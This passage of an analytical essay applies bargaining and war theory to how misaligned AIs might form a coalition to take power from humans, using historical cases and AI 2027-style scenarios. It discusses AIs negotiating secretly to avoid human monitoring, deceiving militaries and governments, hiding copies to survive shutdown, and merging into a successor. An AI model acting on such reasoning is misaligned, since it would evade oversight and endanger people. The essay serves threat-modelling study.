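If A and B have unrelated goals, A gets nothing it wants whether B or humans win, so it has no reason to protect humans from B. Both AIs gain from the coin toss. A and B are in a zero-sum contest with each other only if their goals are opposites. In that case, the toss is worth no more to either than being switched off. Changing the odds doesn't help, because any change that makes the toss better for one makes it worse for the other by the same amount.

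People who see the contest as zero-sum count humans as a possible winner alongside the two AIs, A and B. On this view, one of the three parties always ends up with the universe, so their payoffs always add up to 1. A and B could still both gain at the expense of humans, but A could instead ally with humans against B, and people who hold this view see no reason to expect one alliance more than the other. Their opponents reply that AIs could predict each other's decisions much better than humans could, which would make AIs more reliable partners for each other.

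Goals would have to be almost exactly opposed to keep A and B from cooperating. Suppose each AI values getting the universe at 1 and the other's victory at −*k*. They have a 60% chance of defeating humans, after which each is equally likely to get everything, and staying out is worth 0.05 to each. Joining is worth

0.6 × (0.5 − 0.5*k*) = 0.3 × (1 − *k*)

which is more than 0.05 as long as *k* is below 0.83. Each AI could therefore dislike the other's victory 80% as much as it would like its own and still gain from joining.

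Developers might try to create this opposition, for example by training one AI to find fault with another's work. Some people argue that reversing a goal is mathematically easy, since a system that maximises paperclips needs only a change of sign to minimise them. Others reply that developers would need far more control over neural networks' goals than current training gives them. The second argument seems stronger for misaligned AIs, because their goals are by definition not the ones developers intended. Two systems with opposing jobs could both end up with a goal unrelated to those jobs.

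The zero-sum view is more plausible after humans have lost. If two AIs value the same resources in proportion to their amount, and war would destroy very little, they gain almost nothing by avoiding war. Tomasik notes that such an AI would be indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the universe and a two-thirds chance of all of it. These AIs might well fight each other, but expecting that war would not necessarily have stopped them from attacking humans together first.

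## Hidden information about strength and aims

In the examples so far, A and B know each other's fallbacks, goals and chances of success. Real AI systems would have to estimate these, and each would know more about itself than about its partner. They could miss a deal that would benefit both, because each would have reason to appear stronger or harder to please than it is.

### One offer to a partner of unknown strength

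Suppose A and B are certain to win 100 units if they act together, and A makes a single offer that B can only accept or refuse. If B refuses, A gets 5, and B gets 10 if it is weak or 40 if it is strong. B accepts any offer that gives it at least as much as it would get by refusing. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.8.

If A offers 40, B always accepts and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak and gets only its fallback when B is strong, so it expects

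0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73

A therefore makes the low offer, and the deal fails one time in five. Each failure wastes 55 units, since without a deal, A and a strong B have only 45 in total. A would make the safe offer if it thought B was more than about 35% likely to be strong.

A has no reason to believe B's claim to be strong, because a weak B would make the same claim to get 40 instead of 10.

B could also mislead A about its goals. In the original attempt to take resources from humans, an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would join for 8.3 units, while one that values them in proportion to the fourth root of their amount, so that its returns diminish very quickly, would need 38.6. If A can't tell which kind of AI B is, B can demand the larger share either way.

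Lies about goals can also ruin a trade. Suppose again that A values Earth at 20 and space at 80, that B values them the other way round, and that neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives A space and B Earth, which is worth 80 to each. If A claims to value Earth at 60 and space at 40, the rule gives it all of space and a sixth of Earth. A gains about 3 from the lie and B loses about 13. If B also lies, claiming to value Earth at 40 and space at 60, A gets Earth and B gets space, and each ends up with 20 instead of 80. Both would then want to swap, but proposing it would mean admitting to the lie.

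### Why the parties don't just share what they know

States have the same difficulty before a war. In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it. A party that is sure of winning expects $80 from fighting, so if both are sure, no division can satisfy them. But they can't both be right, and rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. They could therefore settle by pooling their information, but Fearon argues that each also wants good terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that its enemy can't prepare.

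In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about Russian forces in the region and had based its plan of attack on that knowledge. Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused repeated offers of compromise. Japan could hardly have corrected this mistake by explaining its plan, because the plan would have been much less effective once Russia knew it.

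Warnings alone don't solve the problem either. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, since their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make a warning more believable by doing something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its troops, but this can make war more likely.

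AIs planning an attack on humans would have less reason to lie about its chance of success than about their own fallbacks. Suppose A tells B that the chance is 60% when A knows it is 10%. A would be risking its own 5 units on that 10% chance, so it would gain from the lie only if its share of the 100 units were more than 50. B could therefore put some trust in a partner that accepted an even split. B should be more suspicious of a partner with little to lose, such as an AI that expected humans to shut it down soon.

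### When every procedure fails

A could have avoided the risk of failure in the single-offer example by offering 40. Sometimes, though, no way of bargaining can guarantee a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller who has one object and a single possible buyer, under these conditions:

- Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other.
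- The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere within some range.
- The ranges overlap, so a sale might or might not benefit both.
- Both value money in proportion to its amount.
- Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values it more than the seller does. The buyer can understate how much it wants the object, and the seller can overstate it. To get honest answers, a procedure has to leave each of them at least as well off as lying would. Doing that while ensuring that every worthwhile sale goes through costs more, on average, than the sales are worth.

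The same reasoning applies to A and B if they can't be sure that cooperating is worthwhile. Suppose their attempt is again worth 60 expected units, but each AI's fallback is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 60. A deal could benefit both whenever their fallbacks add up to less than 60. This is equivalent to a case that Myerson and Satterthwaite solved. Even the best procedure closes the deal only if the fallbacks add up to 45 or less. It misses 44% of the deals that could benefit both, but these are the least valuable ones, so the AIs lose only about 16% of the possible gain.

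A much simpler procedure does nearly as well. If A and B can only accept or reject an even split, they act together whenever both fallbacks are below 30, and they get 75% of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gain if the median of the seller's possible costs is below the median of the buyer's possible values.

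The theorem doesn't apply if both parties know that a deal would benefit them. If neither AI's fallback could be more than 20, an even split would be worth 30 to each, so both would always accept it. AIs that could take 90% of the world's resources would probably be in this position, unless their chance of success was low. The theorem also may not hold for parties that dislike risk. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that both sides value money in proportion to its amount, and a later version shows that a buyer and seller can close every worthwhile deal if they dislike risk enough. AIs with sharply diminishing returns might therefore find it easier to agree, although they would also be less willing to attack in the first place.

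### Hidden costs and hidden strength in war

A deal that avoids a war always leaves the two sides more to share, because they keep what fighting would have used up or destroyed. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that whether such a deal is always possible depends on what the two sides don't know.

If A and B know their odds of winning a war but not how much it would harm the other, they can divide the resources according to the odds. Both would prefer this to fighting, however much a war would harm them, so neither has to reveal anything.

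Agreement is harder if the AIs don't know each other's strength. Suppose A and B have taken all 100 units and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equally matched AIs have even odds. A strong AI that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win 65% of the time, so it will fight unless it gets about 65 units minus its own cost of fighting. A weak AI can claim to be strong and demand the same share. If war would cost the two sides less than 30 units in total, two AIs that both demand this share can't both get it, and Fey and Ramsay's result implies that no procedure can always prevent war.

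A more destructive war would be easier to avoid. If it destroyed half the resources, a strong AI would expect only 32.5 units from fighting and would accept an even split. So hidden strength is most dangerous to the coalition when one AI could defeat the other while destroying little, for example by disabling only its computers.

### How cartels deal with hidden costs

Firms in a cartel also have reasons to lie about their costs. In the duopoly, the high-cost firm could demand a larger payment under Nash's rule by pretending that it had cut its costs. The low-cost firm might never find out, because the high-cost firm produces nothing under their agreement.

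*Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) examines which agreements are possible when firms can make side payments but don't know each other's costs. Cramton and Palfrey found that if the alternative to an agreement is ordinary competition, the incentive to lie about their costs keeps firms in a large cartel from earning as much as a monopoly would. But a large cartel can overcome this problem if it doesn't need every member's approval. A large group of AIs might likewise have to leave some members out to reach any agreement.

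Cramton and Palfrey found that the problem also becomes less severe in large cartels when the firms are uncertain about a cost they all share. AIs might be in a similar position if they were unsure how well humans could defend themselves. Each would know something about the same question, and all would want the right answer before risking an attack.

A cartel can also choose terms that don't depend on anyone's costs. Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, examined firms whose costs never change, where each firm knows only its own. If the firms are patient enough, and under a common assumption about how costs vary between firms, they do best by charging the same price and sharing the market equally. They could instead reveal their costs through a period of low prices and then let the lower-cost firms produce more, but they would lose more from the low prices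 than they would gain from shifting production.

When costs change over time, the firms can do better by taking turns. A firm that reports a low cost gets more of the market now and less in the next period, which discourages it from lying. AIs that divided the world only once could not use this method.

### Could AIs prove what they are?

AIs might avoid this problem by revealing their goals and strength to each other. An AI is a program, so it could in principle share its code with the other AI, which could read its goals or run copies of it to see which offers it would accept and how well it would fight. In the single-offer example, A and B would always reach a deal if a strong B could prove its strength. A would offer 40 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one, and A's expected share would rise from 73 to 84. A weak B would gain nothing by refusing inspection, because A would take the refusal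 as a sign of weakness.

The AI systems might even be able to reveal secrets that lose their value once the other side knows them. Suppose A has a hidden weapon that would help it win a war against B. B could first commit to giving A a larger share if an inspection confirmed that the weapon worked, and A would then reveal it. This works only if B can't break its commitment. A would also give B a warning just by telling it that there is something to inspect.

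Inspection also works only if the code an AI shows is the code it runs. A could give B a stronger or friendlier version of itself and keep the real one elsewhere. The two could avoid this by building a joint successor, since both would see what went into it. But the weight of each AI's goals in the successor could still depend on that AI's strength, including weapons, computers and human allies that don't appear in any code.

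AIs might not be able to read each other's goals either. Gatlen, in a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, argues that a network's values are probably fused with the rest of it. He gives about a 90% chance that the story's most advanced American system would need more than a year to extract its own values accurately and transplant them into another system. This is one person's guess, but such a delay would be a serious obstacle to building a joint successor. AIs with goals that are easier to read might have an advantage, because they could cooperate more easily. But companies might not build them, and an AI can be very capable without being easy to understand.

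Running copies avoids the need to read goals, but a copy that realised it was in a test could behave as its owner wanted, and a weaker AI might not notice. Gatlen similarly argues that the weaker AI could not check a jointly built successor for hidden flaws. He compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car will pay less for any car. The weaker AI would want a larger share to make up for the risk of deception, and the stronger one might refuse.

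Gatlen suggests that two AIs might prefer a lottery in which one of them is deleted. If a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger AI in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker one in control, they could instead hold a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting the weaker AI and a 20% chance of deleting the stronger. Each would double its chance of taking control without merging its goals with the other's. But they would first have to agree on the odds of the fight, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own chance of winning.

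An AI might not know its own strength very well. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into a probability of victory, and that AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations. He is writing about wars between AIs and humans, but both problems would also make a war between AIs hard to predict. He adds that bluffing may be more effective under so much uncertainty.

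Even if the AIs hid nothing from each other, they might not reach the same estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AIs may start from different assumptions about how others behave because of chance differences in their training or the opponents they trained against. One AI might then take a threat seriously while the other thought it was a bluff. Experience might not correct this, because several explanations of an opponent's thinking can fit the same behaviour.

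### Bargaining without humans noticing

Misaligned AIs would have to exchange and check all this information in secret. Cartels have the same problem. Chan and Zhang (2012), in *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring*, note that a cartel would find it hard to make lying impossible without making the authorities suspicious. Mouraviev (2006), in *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication*, models firms that must choose between colluding silently and meeting to compare past output. Meeting gives the firms better information, but the authorities may discover the meetings and use them as proof of collusion.

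Many ways for an AI to prove its strength would also be visible to humans. It could demonstrate a cyberattack or take over a data centre, much as a state mobilises troops, but humans might then shut it down. Transferring a complete copy of itself would also be risky. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4's developers might have noticed the theft of its copy.

Secrecy also limits how long AIs can talk. If A could keep making offers, it could offer 40 after B refused 10. Even a weak B might then refuse 10 and wait for 40.

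Suppose A can make two offers, but there is a 10% chance that humans discover the talks after the first offer and end them, leaving both AIs with their fallbacks. A weak B that waits gets 40 if the talks continue and its fallback of 10 if they end, so it expects 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37. A therefore has to offer 37 in the first round for a weak B to accept. A strong B refuses 37 and waits for 40.

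| Chance that humans end the talks after the first offer | First offer that a weak B accepts | What A expects | Chance that the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 60 | 0% |
| 10% | 37 | 61.3 | 2% |
| 50% | 25 | 66.5 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 73 | 20% |

If humans never interrupt the talks, hidden strength can at most delay a deal. The more likely humans are to intervene, the more often the deal fails. Monitoring communication between AIs could therefore prevent some agreements even if it never revealed what the AIs were planning. But when the risk of discovery is small, A gains so little from starting low that it might offer 40 at the start to avoid the risk.

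Repeated offers help less if one AI has irrevocably committed to its demands, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, or if the first refusal leads to an attack with highly destructive weapons.

AIs that were short of time could settle for an even split or one based on their computing power, since either would require few messages and little inspection. If there was enough to divide, each AI could accept such a crude split without knowing much about the others.

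## Keeping to the division after humans have lost

A and B could settle on an even split in a few messages. But once they had defeated humans, either could try to take the other's half, with no court or government to stop it. This commitment problem might keep an AI from joining the attack.

### When one partner becomes stronger

Suppose A's part in the attack is to seize weapons factories and data centres, so victory leaves A far stronger than B. If they fought over the 100 units, A would win 95% of the time and the war would destroy 10 units. B could expect only 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 units from fighting, so A could demand all the rest, whatever they had agreed. When B decides whether to join, it therefore expects

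0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 units

which is less than its fallback of 5, and it stays out. A can't change B's mind by promising more, because it could break a promise of 80 units as easily as one of 50.

B would gain from joining unless it expected to become very weak, with less than about a 9% chance of winning the later war. It would accept even worse odds if it felt unsafe under human control. If it thought humans had an even chance of shutting it down, staying under their control would be worth only 2.5 units to it, so 2.7 units would be enough to make it join.

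Lotteries and payments have the same weakness. In the earlier example of the ten-sided die, the stronger country can attack anyway if it loses the roll. The weaker country could instead surrender in return for a payment worth its one chance in ten of winning, but the stronger country could then take the payment back along with everything else.

An AI that is losing ground also has a reason to attack early. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Before 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to avoid a war by promising restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that Germany could not have relied on the promise, because a stronger Russia would have had reason to push harder.

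Suppose A and B are equally strong after their victory and hold 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 10% of the resources, and B learns that A's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%. If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 90 = 45 units. If it waits, A could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 units from fighting and won't settle for less, so B would get at most 28. B therefore attacks, although both would have preferred to keep 50 units each.

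Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several apparently different kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power like this one. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, no agreement can prevent a war when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the resources that a war would destroy.

| Fraction that a war would destroy | Rise in one side's chance of winning that makes war unavoidable |
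|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 |
| 20% | More than 25 |
| 40% | More than 67 |
| 50% | No rise is large enough |

A state usually needs years to gain that much on a rival, but an AI might do it in weeks by finding a better training method. Even in the example where B strikes early, each AI expects 0.6 × 45 = 27 units from joining the attack on humans, more than five times its fallback.

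A large advantage from striking first can also make an agreement impossible to keep, even if neither side is getting stronger. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Unlike a cartel member who has been cheated, a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Suppose whichever AI struck first would win 70% of the time. Each would then need 70 units, minus its own losses from fighting, to accept peace. They have only 100 to share, so peace holds only if their combined losses from fighting would exceed 40 units. An attack that disabled the other side's computers and left everything else intact might cause much smaller losses. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself, because the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology they went to war with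 in 1914.

### The Balkan League

In March 1912 Bulgaria and Serbia allied against the Ottoman Empire, and a secret appendix to their treaty set out how they would divide what they conquered. According to Pollitecon's *Treaty Of Friendship And Alliance*, they would hold all their gains in common and divide them within three months of peace. Bulgaria would get the land east of the Rhodope mountains and the river Struma, and Serbia the land north and west of the Shar mountains. Most of Macedonia lay in between. Project Rastko describes a plan to give this region autonomy. If that proved impossible, Bulgaria would get the larger part and the Tsar of Russia would decide who got the rest.

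Even this incomplete agreement took hard bargaining. Nekljudov (1920), in *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, recalls that the two sides argued over every hill, village and stream. They also still deeply distrusted each other. Dymarski (2014) concludes that Bulgaria, Serbia and their later ally Greece each intended to take as much of Macedonia as possible, regardless of the treaties.

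The allies attacked in October 1912 anyway and quickly defeated the Ottomans. Two changes then upset the division. Austria-Hungary and other powers insisted on an independent Albania, which denied Serbia the Adriatic coast it had expected, so Serbia demanded more of Macedonia instead. Serbian and Greek troops had also occupied most of Macedonia while Bulgaria's main army was fighting further east. Serbia now held land that the treaty gave to Bulgaria, and nobody could make it leave.

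Serbia and Greece then combined against Bulgaria, their former partner. They agreed to support each other's proposed borders, including those with Bulgaria, in the agreement that appears in Pollitecon's *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia*. Bulgaria attacked them both at the end of June 1913, a month after the peace treaty with the Ottomans and before the Tsar had ruled on the disputed land. *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe* attributes the order to attack to Bulgaria's ruler, Ferdinand. Bulgaria lost within weeks and had to give up most of Macedonia.

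Victory had changed who held the land, which changed each side's reasons to keep the treaty, much as Fearon's theory would suggest. But Bulgaria probably also misjudged its chances, since it fought two armies at once and lost.

The allies' distrust of each other didn't save the Ottomans from the joint attack, because their quarrel became a war only after the Ottomans had lost. The Ottomans used that war to retake Adrianople (now Edirne). They could do so because they still had an army, which humans might not have after a successful AI takeover.

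*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, a 2021 study co-written by the political scientist Scott Wolford, examines 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later fought each other. The study links these later wars to shifts in power within the coalition, but only where the defeated side was not too powerful. An enemy that might recover gives the victors a reason to stay together, and AIs that defeated humans completely would lose that reason. The count leaves out coalitions that never formed because their members feared betrayal, so it can't show how often that fear protects the intended victim.

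### Staying dependent on each other

Two AIs could try to make themselves dependent on each other. Suppose A runs the power stations, B runs the chip factories, and each has 50 units of resources. If either destroyed the other, the total would shrink from 100 units to 40, so the attacker would lose 10 even if it took everything left. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* uses this idea to explain why Agent-4 and its Chinese partner stay loyal in their first months together. Each would like to cooperate until it could seize power alone, but neither reaches that point.

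Dependence protects the division only as long as neither AI learns to do the other's job. If A worked out how to make chips and could keep 60 units by itself, it would gain by attacking B. Cooperation can speed up this learning. In the scenario, Agent-4 teaches its partner so much that the partner nearly matches it within weeks, and the Chinese company then freezes its copies of Agent-4. The alliance survives because both AIs still face a stronger United States. Dependence also supports only fairly even splits. If A's agreed share were 30 units, it would gain by attacking even if only 40 units survived.

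The stronger AI could also give away some of its power. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon suggests that this reduced the rivals' reason to start a preventive war. A and B could similarly share captured weapons and data centres so that neither pulled ahead. But such transfers can endanger whoever makes them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. A main reason was that Finland expected him to use them to press for more.

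### Merging into a joint successor

If A and B both handed everything to a joint successor, neither would be left to betray the other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how two AIs could do this without trusting each other. The AIs design the successor together and replace themselves with it in stages, each checking that the other is doing the same. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as everything the other side has.

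Suppose A and B have 50 data centres each. A side that broke the agreement would have 50 data centres against 50 at the start, 35 against 65 when the replacement was 30% complete, and 10 against 90 at 80%. Breaking the agreement is therefore most tempting at the start. If A had 70 data centres and B had 30, A would outnumber its opponents until it had replaced 20 of its own, so B could insist that A replace those 20 first. Either side could also hide some data centres, but the successor would hunt for them once it ran most of the infrastructure.

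The AIs would also have to specify the successor's goals carefully. *A Common-Sense Case* proposes a weighted sum of the parents' values, but the weights don't work like shares. Suppose A and B both value resources in proportion to their amount, and the successor maximises

0.7 × (A's units) + 0.3 × (B's units)

Every unit the successor moves from B to A raises this total by 0.4, so it gives A all 100 units. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between all divisions. But if it could turn resources into what A wanted even slightly more efficiently than into what B wanted, it would again give A everything.

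The result is less extreme if the parents have diminishing returns. If both value resources at the square root of their amount, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give A about 84 units and B about 16. A split of 70 to 30 would require weights of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. The AIs could avoid this problem by writing the division itself into the successor's goals, for example as a rule that 30% of all resources must serve B's goals.

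Weights work better when the parents want different things. If A mainly values space and B mainly values Earth, a successor with equal weights would give each the place it prefers. The parents might also disagree about facts, such as whether a new source of energy will work. Each would then expect to gain from a successor that gave more weight to whichever parent turned out to be right. This is a bet, and an overconfident AI could lose most of its share without being able to back out.

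All this assumes that AIs can give a successor exactly the goals they choose. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has worked out how to align superintelligent systems. Gatlen is more doubtful. In *AI 2027*, the American system Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself in about a month. Gatlen gives a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align the successor well enough in that time, and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had succeeded. These figures are intuitions, but combining two AIs' goals should be harder than passing on one AI's, and A and B would also have to check each other's work.

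### Appointing an enforcer

A and B could instead keep their separate goals and territories and build a third AI to enforce the border between them. The 2026 scenario compares this to citizens submitting to a government because it stops their neighbours from stealing. An enforcer would not need to understand or combine its makers' goals, so it might be easier to build than a joint successor. But A and B would still exist and could grow stronger, so the enforcer would have to stay ahead of both or limit their growth.

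An enforcer strong enough to stop either AI could also rob them both. If its goals were mistaken, A and B could lose everything, and they might not discover the mistake until they could no longer resist. A and B would also have to foresee many future disputes. Even a clear border between two regions of space wouldn't settle who owns a discovery that both helped to make, or what A may do in its own region if B objects.

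In a discussion of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, one reader objects that the concept of ownership becomes strange when AIs control resources on this scale. Another replies that owning something would still mean being able to decide how to use it and to keep others away from it, and imagines the enforcer using a robotic police force. If so, each AI's share would be secure only as long as the enforcer was willing to protect it.

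The Tsar of Russia had a similar role in the treaty of 1912, but he could only give a ruling and had no troops in Macedonia to enforce it. A and B would need an enforcer that already had power over them both when the dispute began, so they would have to build that enforcer while each still believed it needed the deal.

### Deleting one AI by lottery

Gatlen's elimination lottery would avoid a lasting division. In his example, the leading American and Chinese AIs have 40% and 10% chances of winning a fight, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. A lottery would raise their chances of winning to 80% and 20%.

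Any lottery that gave the American AI a chance between 40% and 90% would be better for both than fighting, so they would have to bargain over the odds as they would over shares. Odds of 80 to 20 would raise each side's chance by the same proportion. Nash's rule would add 25 percentage points to each side's chance, giving odds of 65 to 35.

Powell shows that some lottery of this kind is better for both sides than a costly fight, even if they can't divide the prize. He compares this to companies that choose arbitration because it costs less than going to court. Arbitration works only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

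The AI that loses the lottery has a strong reason to break the agreement, because it will be deleted if it obeys. If it fights, its chance of taking control is 40% for the American AI and 10% for the Chinese AI. If both would rather fight than accept deletion, the lottery only postpones the war. Each could give the other the means to delete it, but then either could use them before the draw. As Gatlen points out, there would be no stronger third party to prevent this.

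The winner would also have to find every copy of the loser. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 survives an official shutdown by hiding copies of itself in cloud computing centres and cryptocurrency-mining facilities around the world. An AI with hidden copies could agree to a deletion lottery without really risking its existence. If the AIs built a third system that could supervise the draw and hunt for hidden copies, they could probably use it to enforce an ordinary division instead.

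### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Two detailed scenarios describe how AIs might make such a deal and keep it. They don't show how likely this is, because their writers decided whether the deal would hold.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, companies keep racing, and the leading American system is Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to protect its own interests. In early 2028 the leading Chinese system, DeepCent-2, realises that Agent-5 is gathering power, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Both systems are misaligned and have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each then tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying new weapons, so both militaries give their AI more control.

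In 2029 the two countries make peace. The AIs propose that a new system, Consensus-1, replace them both. It is supposed to promote the success of America, China and everyone else, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. International monitors watch as America replaces all the chips that run Agent-5, and China does something similar. Humans therefore unknowingly help enforce the agreement that will disempower them. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

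Kokotajlo and colleagues never say how much weight each AI's goals receive. They describe the new Earth as Agent-4's idea of utopia. In a note, they add that it also represents the Chinese system's goals, which they left out because the details didn't seem important. The story is therefore much more informative about how AIs might enforce a bargain than about how they might reach one.

Before the merger, the two AIs cooperate because both want to avoid fighting each other and because humans could still shut them down. During the merger, the staged replacement keeps them to the deal. Afterwards, nobody is left to break it, because Consensus-1 has no rival. The AIs settle their division and build the successor before humans have lost, so the victory cannot make one of them stronger and tempt it to take the rest. An AI that feared betrayal would have good reason to insist on this order, but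 building a successor in secret while humans still control the data centres could be much harder than building it afterwards.

According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the hard part would be ensuring that both sides carry out the replacement. Gatlen questions whether there would be a deal at all, because Agent-5 might be so much more capable than DeepCent-2 that it would have little reason to share. DeepCent-2 could still do it serious harm, for example by persuading China to bomb American data centres. Gatlen gives about a 70% chance that this risk would make Agent-5 prefer a deal if negotiating were effortless, but he thinks the difficulties of negotiating and checking would make cooperation implausible.

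### A three-way split of space

In the 2026 scenario, the AIs divide space before anyone has won. Deep-2 gets half, and Agent-4 and Elara-3, the system loyal to its American developers, get a quarter each.

Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of the governments that use Agent-4. Together they get 75%, which is more than their strength would justify, since the author says they would probably lose an all-out war. Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything.

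This implies a very strong dislike of risk. Suppose Elara-3 had a 90% chance of keeping all of space if it refused, and it ignored the harm of the war itself. It would then accept a quarter only if it valued that quarter at least 90% as much as the whole. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have much less to lose, since the United States would soon overtake them if they did nothing, so their threat to fight is easier to believe. An AI that shares humans' horror of war may therefore get worse terms than its strength would suggest.

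Different things hold the agreement together as the story goes on:

| Period | What holds the deal together | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2027 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 need each other against the United States | One of them becomes able to seize power alone |
| December 2027 to spring 2028 | Inspections, closed data centres, cut cables and mass surveillance | Hidden chips or weapons, or an economic collapse that makes governments withdraw |
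| Spring to late 2028 | Devices that check what servers are doing, and the first chips that run only Consensus-1 | One side cheats before Consensus-1 runs most of the world's AI chips |
| From 2029 | Consensus-1, which here acts as an enforcer | A flaw in Consensus-1's goals |

The months after the deal are the most dangerous. Elara-3 could become superintelligent and easily defeat Agent-4 and Deep-2, or those two could develop decisive weapons. Data centres have to close because inspectors can easily see whether a computer is switched off. Intelligence agencies also search for undeclared chips and hope these make up less than 5% of the world's AI computing power. If the treaty fails, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are ready to return to their takeover plan.

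At the end of 2028, the three AIs still aren't entirely sure they have built their agreement into Consensus-1 correctly. Humans have even less assurance. The White House knows about the secret division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide it from the governments that host them. Those governments accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is and see few alternatives besides war.

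The author thinks the deal could plausibly hold or collapse into a world war, and wrote about success largely because it was easier to model. The two scenarios aren't independent, because the later one borrows Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author isn't sure whether that reflects something real or a lack of imagination. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, finds the events of the later story a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war.

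## Whether humans could outbid the coalition

Humans could try to buy off one of the AIs, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 bought off Elara-3. In the original example, humans hold 90 of the 100 units, and they could offer A some of these to inform on B instead of joining it.

### Three parties and no stable split

Suppose humans and two AI systems, A and B, are equally strong, and any two of them can take all 100 units from the third without losing anything. A and B agree to take 50 each. Humans, who would get nothing, offer A 60 units and keep 40. B would now get nothing, so it offers humans 50, which is better than the 40 they would have with A. A then offers B 60, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

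The core is the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by breaking away together. Here it is empty. If *a*, *b* and *h* are the three shares, no pair would gain by breaking away only if

a + b ≥ 100, a + h ≥ 100 and b + h ≥ 100

Adding these together gives 2 × (a + b + h) ≥ 300, so the shares would have to total at least 150, but there are only 100 units.

Nothing in this game favours one pair over another, so the game supports the zero-sum view that A is as likely to ally with humans as with B. Even then, humans would get nothing one time in three.

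All three might keep the peace if fighting would destroy resources or could fail. An even split gives any two parties 66.7 units between them, so no pair would gain by attacking the third if the fight destroyed more than a third of the resources. Nor would a pair gain from an attack with only a 60% chance of success, because it could expect only 60 units on average.

When the core is empty, theory suggests that somebody gets left out. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, found that only a two-player coalition can form in such games without side payments. People don't always behave this way. Szopa had three players divide a payoff when each knew what every player and every pair could earn separately. Even with an empty core, all three most often reached an agreement, and the weakest player usually got more than Szopa's theory predicted.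 The players may have felt uncomfortable about leaving someone with nothing, a discomfort that misaligned AIs might not share.

### Small coalitions and the AIs they leave out

The political scientist William Riker argued that people form coalitions just large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share. His size principle, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, assumes a zero-sum contest between rational players who have perfect information and can make side payments. Hardin's *Hollow Victory* (1976) showed that Riker's proof works only for a very restricted class of such contests. Governments often don't fit the principle. Among about 700 Western European cabinets between 1945 and 2021, coalitions with more parties than they needed were more common than the smallest winning ones, especially in economically turbulent times.

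*A Common-Sense Case* uses similar reasoning to explain why AIs would leave humans out. Any of the AIs could help humans join the agreement, but then the AIs would have to divide the universe among more parties. A has the same motive to leave B out if A and humans can win without B.

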